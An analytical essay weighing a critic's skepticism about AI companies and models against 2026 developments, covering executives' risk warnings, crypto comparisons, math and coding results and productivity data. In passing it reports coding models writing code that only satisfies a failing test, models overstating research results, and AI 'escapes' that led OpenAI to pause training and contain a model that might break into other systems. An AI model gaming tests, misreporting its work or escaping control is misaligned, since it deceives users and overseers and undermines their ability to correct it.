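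But a thesis can explain an event afterwards without having predicted it. Suppose sincere leaders would pause after such an escape eight times in ten, and performers, who might find either course useful, would pause five times in ten. After seeing a pause, someone who started at even odds should put the odds that the leaders are sincere at 8 to 5, or about 62%. The figures are invented, but a thesis that fits every outcome equally well gradually becomes less likely as a rival's predictions come true.

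How much the pause weakens this argument depends on what OpenAI gave up. The September pause lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI was also short of computing power that month and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company that needs chips for its customers gives up less by training fewer models. It would also want to contain a model that might break into other companies' systems, whatever its leaders thought about AGI. The pauses are decent evidence that OpenAI took the escapes seriously, but weaker evidence that its leaders believe their grander predictions.

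Warning that AI is dangerous can also help companies raise money, because it suggests that only a few of them can build it safely, but it frightens consumers, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* points out that both companies followed their warnings with bigger models and filings to list their shares. In the same month, Amodei called for binding regulation. His call would be stronger evidence of sincerity if Anthropic backed a law that cost it more than its competitors.

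Anthropic has sometimes turned down the chance to sound frightening. In August it disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. It said that it routinely trains experimental versions it never means to release, when it could have hinted that the model was too dangerous for the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But a company about to sell shares also has reasons to sound calm. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to reassure Wall Street and governments at once.

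If the danger is kayfabe, an act kept up for the public, people inside the companies should be calmer in private than their leaders are in public. Reporting from autumn 2026 suggests the opposite. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

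Unlike Diehl's critics, the anonymous sources don't get a platform from their warnings. Employees who own shares would probably also lose money if their company couldn't release its best models. The sources may not be typical, since worried people have more reason to call a reporter. Even so, their warnings are the opposite of what the strong thesis predicts, at least for the staff. They are weaker evidence in the executives' favor, because employees told Mills they feared their bosses would choose profits over safety, a suspicion Diehl shares.

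The lawsuits and investigations now facing the labs may still turn up evidence for Diehl's strong thesis. Examples would be internal messages in which leaders mocked their own public forecasts, or board papers that planned for AGI decades later than the date investors had heard.

The weaker thesis could be true even if everyone is sincere, because investors and funders may choose people who believe in AGI over those who don't. Testing this requires a different method, such as comparing funding for similar startups or grant proposals that do and don't mention AGI.

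## What Diehl grants to AI, and whether the doubts held

Diehl distrusts what AI executives say in public, but he uses their products. In *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst*, he says that language models help him start on boilerplate (routine code that varies little from one program to the next), think through tricky logic problems and reword documentation. He goes further in *What is AI actually worth?*, accepting that coding assistants make programmers more productive and may eliminate many entry-level programming jobs. He cites the Nobel-winning research on protein folding, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, as a sign of AI's potential, and he calls AI "a real, durable and lasting industry". Even in *Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart*, the essay most dismissive of the idea that the models understand anything, he credits them with "enormous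 genuine utility".

These concessions invalidate the main point of the analogy with crypto. Unlike a token, a company that sells a useful tool can earn income, so only the price of its shares can be a bubble.

The economist Paul Krugman makes the same distinction. He thinks AI clearly has real applications, while crypto still seems to have none beyond money laundering. But he thinks AI shares could still be overpriced, as internet shares were in 1999. He cites Pets.com, a dot-com company that failed even though selling pet supplies online was a sound idea, and says he now buys cat food from Chewy, a later company in the same business.

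A useful product can still be a bad business. Krugman suspects that the big technology companies are spending on AI largely to fend off rivals, which should make them less profitable. Diehl says the companies behind coding assistants lose a lot of money and depend on a few suppliers of models, which is consistent with what he concedes about the tools' usefulness. His claim that a fantasy of replacing workers drives most corporate AI spending is harder to reconcile with his expectation that the tools will replace many junior programmers, because some of the managers buying them would then be saving real wages.

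### How other crypto critics see AI

Some other critics of crypto wrote about AI before Diehl did and stressed the similarities between the two far more. In March 2023, Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and activist, opened his Pluralistic essay *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble* with the story of Long Island Iced Tea. The drinks company's shares soared when it renamed itself Long Blockchain in 2017. Doctorow called both blockchain and AI solutions in search of a problem.

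Investors repeated the episode almost exactly in April 2026, when the shoe company Allbirds announced a move into AI. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company had never sold an AI product and had no experience with data centers. Its shares rose 580%, according to *Pivot to AI*, a podcast episode subtitled "Long Island Iced AI" (Gerard, 2026). Some shares with an AI label evidently trade much as crypto tokens do, but this is little evidence about companies that sell AI to paying customers.

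In June 2023, Gerard and Amy Castor, who both write about crypto, called AI "the same grift" and said that the same people were often behind it. Their examples included Sequoia, a venture firm that had published a glowing profile of FTX's founder before it embraced AI, and Paradigm, a crypto fund that had widened its focus to include AI. They conceded that the technology "is interesting and does things". The overlap in people is real, but it is a poor guide to the product. Sequoia misjudged FTX and then invested in Anthropic, whose valuation has since multiplied.

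Doctorow has moved closer to Diehl's position. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow (2023) separated technology bubbles that leave something behind from those that don't. He counted a few programmers trained in Rust among crypto's meager remains (quoted in Slashdot's *What Kind of Bubble Is AI?*). In *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"*, Doctorow (2026) still describes the boom as a pump-and-dump and sees no path to profit for the AI companies. But he now calls AI a normal technology with some useful tools, says that programmers who enjoy their coding assistants have a point, and expects cheap chips and open models to outlast the crash. Better models probably wouldn't change his mind about the boom. In a June podcast interview with Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026), *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, he argued that the investment bubble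 and the new working arrangements built on it matter more than what the technology can do.

In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, Molly White, who made her name documenting crypto's failures, compared the AI models she tried in 2024 to a sloppy intern. They caught typos in her newsletter and wrote short pieces of code that worked. She found AI more broadly useful than blockchains, but doubted that a "kind of useful" tool could justify its electricity use, the poor pay of the workers who label its data and the job losses it causes. Diehl mentions such harms, but his AI essays are mostly about money and technical limits.

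White also wrote that nobody could build a hundred-billion-dollar industry on a technology that is only kind of useful. Anthropic and OpenAI alone now have annualized revenue of roughly $130bn, so either she was wrong about the industry or the tools have become more than kind of useful. In January 2026, ten months before Anthropic's record listing, she wrote in *The year of technoligarchy* that she saw signs the AI bubble was popping.

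White's newest comparison between AI and crypto is political, and Diehl doesn't make it in his AI essays even though he once campaigned against the crypto lobby. In *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, White counts more than $400m in contributions from the two industries and their executives in the 2026 election cycle. Josh Vlasto, a longtime adviser to crypto's main network of campaign groups, also heads a pro-AI network, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz funds both networks. But AI companies sometimes fund opposing sides. In one New York primary, a group backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz spent $6.3m against a candidate, while an Anthropic-backed group spent about $3.5m supporting the same candidate.

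### Diehl's technical doubts

Diehl's doubts about the technology are mostly specific enough to check:

- **February 2024:** Language models have no world model, meaning an internal picture of how things are. They can't tell truth from falsehood, and only a different architecture could change that.
- **June 2025:** Making models bigger brings less and less. A fully automated software engineer is a distant prospect, and models are too unreliable for the vast majority of knowledge work.
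- **July 2025:** Models can't reason abstractly, and users barely notice the improvements since GPT-4.
- **August 2025:** Progress from scale is late on its S-curve, the point at which a technology's fast growth levels off.

The August claim comes from *The Stochastic Code Monkey Theorem*, Diehl's most detailed account of working with the models. He reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could find one typo in hundreds of thousands of lines of code, then get stuck in a loop on a simple text replacement. He found Anthropic's Claude models duller but more dependable, and OpenAI's GPT-5 "next to useless" for anything beyond trivial scripts.

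Diehl listed faults that any programmer using these tools in 2025 would have recognized. The models called functions that didn't exist and left placeholders in important places. When he asked a model to fix a failing test, it would often write code that produced only the answer the test expected and leave the bug in place. He also cited a finding that AI-written code had security flaws in 45% of cases. He still advised experienced engineers to learn the tools and surround them with automatic checks. He named coding as one of the few uses that brought in revenue, though he warned that venture capital was holding prices down and that this wouldn't last.

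### A test in category theory

Six months later, in *Can Opus 4.6 do Category Theory in Lean?*, Diehl described a harder task, building a small mathematical library with a new Anthropic model. Category theory studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. Lean, the proof checker, is also a programming language. For about ten years, Diehl has rewritten this library in each new language of this kind to see what the language can do.

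Diehl and Opus 4.6 wrote about 900 lines in two 30-minute sessions. The model handled the basic definitions easily. Defining a category, for instance, requires a proof that chained maps can be grouped either way, (f ∘ g) ∘ h = f ∘ (g ∘ h), which Lean can often complete in one or two commands. Diehl was "a little charmed" when the model also proved the Yoneda lemma, which implies that the maps into an object determine what the object is.

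Opus 4.6 needed more help proving that a monad is a monoid in the category of endofunctors, a theorem that functional programmers know as a joke. It means that a structure programmers use to chain computations obeys the same rules as multiplication, one level of abstraction up. The model got the structure right, but its proof was so cluttered that Diehl had to guide it through a rewrite, which cut the main definition from 22 lines to 7. The model also struggled to plan several steps ahead.

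Diehl's verdict was "yes, kinda mostly". He gave much of the credit to software that let the model read Lean's error messages and try again. In informal trials, giving the model more time to think didn't obviously improve the result.

This is modest evidence of ability. The theorems are in textbooks, Diehl was steering, and he doesn't count how often he stepped in. Models did much worse on a harder test from the same winter. Rongge (2026), in *LeanCat benchmark (category theory in Lean 4)*, reported that the best model solved about 8% of 100 problems on a single try and 12% within four. *LeanCat* (2025), the accompanying paper, covers Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so Diehl's model was slightly newer. The LeanCat problems also require a model to work with Lean's large existing library, while Diehl's project started from nothing.

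Diehl's view of the models changed. In July 2025 he said they couldn't reason abstractly, and in August he placed them late on the S-curve. In February 2026 he wrote that they had become "exponentially better in the last six months". He compared their errors to those of a graduate student in a first semester with Lean, and left it to philosophers whether to call the process reasoning. In that essay he doesn't mention or withdraw his earlier claims, and he doesn't discuss what AI companies are worth. He could argue that scale alone had stalled and better tools made the difference. But he had also told readers that the improvements were hard to notice, which conflicts with the rapid improvement he later described.

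### The claims against 2026

The claim about abstract reasoning proved wrong before the year ended. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as the mathematician Gil Kalai (November 2026) describes in "The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False". The conjecture concerns how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a many-sided shape to another. A cube has six faces, and its farthest corners are three edges apart. In d dimensions, a cube has 2d faces, and its farthest corners are d edges apart. Under the conjecture, the distance between any shape's farthest corners stays below some fixed power of its number of faces. The disproof shows that in some families of shapes the distance grows faster than any such power.

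The model can't have copied the answer from its training text, because nobody had found one. Diehl complained that people compare models by "vibes", but he exempted tasks with yes-or-no answers, so the complaint doesn't apply to this result. The disproof passed Lean, the checker he had used in February. It also came from the company whose best model he had called next to useless for serious coding fifteen months earlier. The result shows little sign that progress stalled in 2025.

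The claim about world models is harder to judge because Diehl ties it to having a concept of truth, but a narrower version was already doubtful when he wrote. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity, the model's next moves fitted the altered board. This kind of architecture can therefore represent a very small world. It is a separate question whether today's models represent the real world reliably, and a proof about polyhedra will not settle whether they understand anything.

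Diehl's fully automated engineer is much closer than he expected. AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions on their own, now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Paul Dix on a million lines of AI-written code that became reliable after a couple of months of refinement and now runs on millions of developers' machines. Willison also describes a program that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. A swarm of agents wrote it, making 29,684 changes in three weeks, or about one a minute.

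Both projects had an original to copy, so the agents could keep checking their work against it. Dix thinks this objection understates the achievement, and he may be right, but most software has no finished version to check against. People also still decide what to build. Dan Luu, who uses agents heavily, writes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that agents still do things that would get a human employee fired immediately.

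Diehl's doubt has held up best in research. Epoch AI (October 2026), in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. Diehl had written that the models lacked the awareness and taste to direct themselves, and this looks like an example. A researcher running experiments has no proof checker to reject a bad step at once, and has to decide which experiments are worth the money and whether a small gain is real.

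### The 95% figure and the missing productivity

Diehl's remaining claim, that models can't do most knowledge work, depends on what happens inside companies. In *What is AI actually worth?* he cites a 95% failure rate for corporate AI projects from recent studies, but doesn't name them. The figure almost certainly comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by NANDA, a project at MIT. Its researchers reviewed about 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

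They found that 60% of organizations had looked at AI tools built for a particular business task, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had put one into regular use. The 95% therefore includes companies that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, 75% failed to put the tool into regular use. Far more organizations, nearly 40%, reported deploying general chatbots. The sample was small and far from random, and a project that took longer than the study to pay off would count as a failure. The study is reasonable evidence that companies found custom AI tools hard to adopt in early 2025, but weak evidence that the tools were worthless.

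The essay's date is also a problem. Diehl lists it under 17 June 2025, a month before the NANDA report, and the title in his list differs slightly from the one on the essay's own page. If the report is his source, he revised the text later, and some of what looks like a forecast may be hindsight.

Better evidence for his doubt comes from the economy as a whole. In "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". If AI were already doing most office work, those gains would surely be clearer. Furman's finding doesn't settle what the models can do, though, because companies can take years to reorganize around a new tool.

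The time spent checking may explain part of the gap. Suppose a report takes an employee an hour to write. A model drafts it in two minutes, the employee spends 20 minutes checking the draft, and one draft in five is so bad that the employee writes the report from scratch. The average time is 2 + 20 + 12 = 34 minutes, a saving of 26. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average rises to 59 minutes and the saving almost disappears, even though the model is as good as before. Programmers and mathematicians can automate much of the checking, but someone writing a legal opinion or a market forecast mostly can't.

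Companies have begun asking what they get for the money. Prof G Media quotes an April memo in which Meta's chief technology officer told employees that the amount of AI they used was no measure of its impact. It also reports that Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, thinks widespread adoption depends on the price of using models falling by 20% this year and 90% the next. Those cuts would leave the price at 8% of its starting level, so the companies selling AI would need 12.5 times as much use to keep the same revenue.
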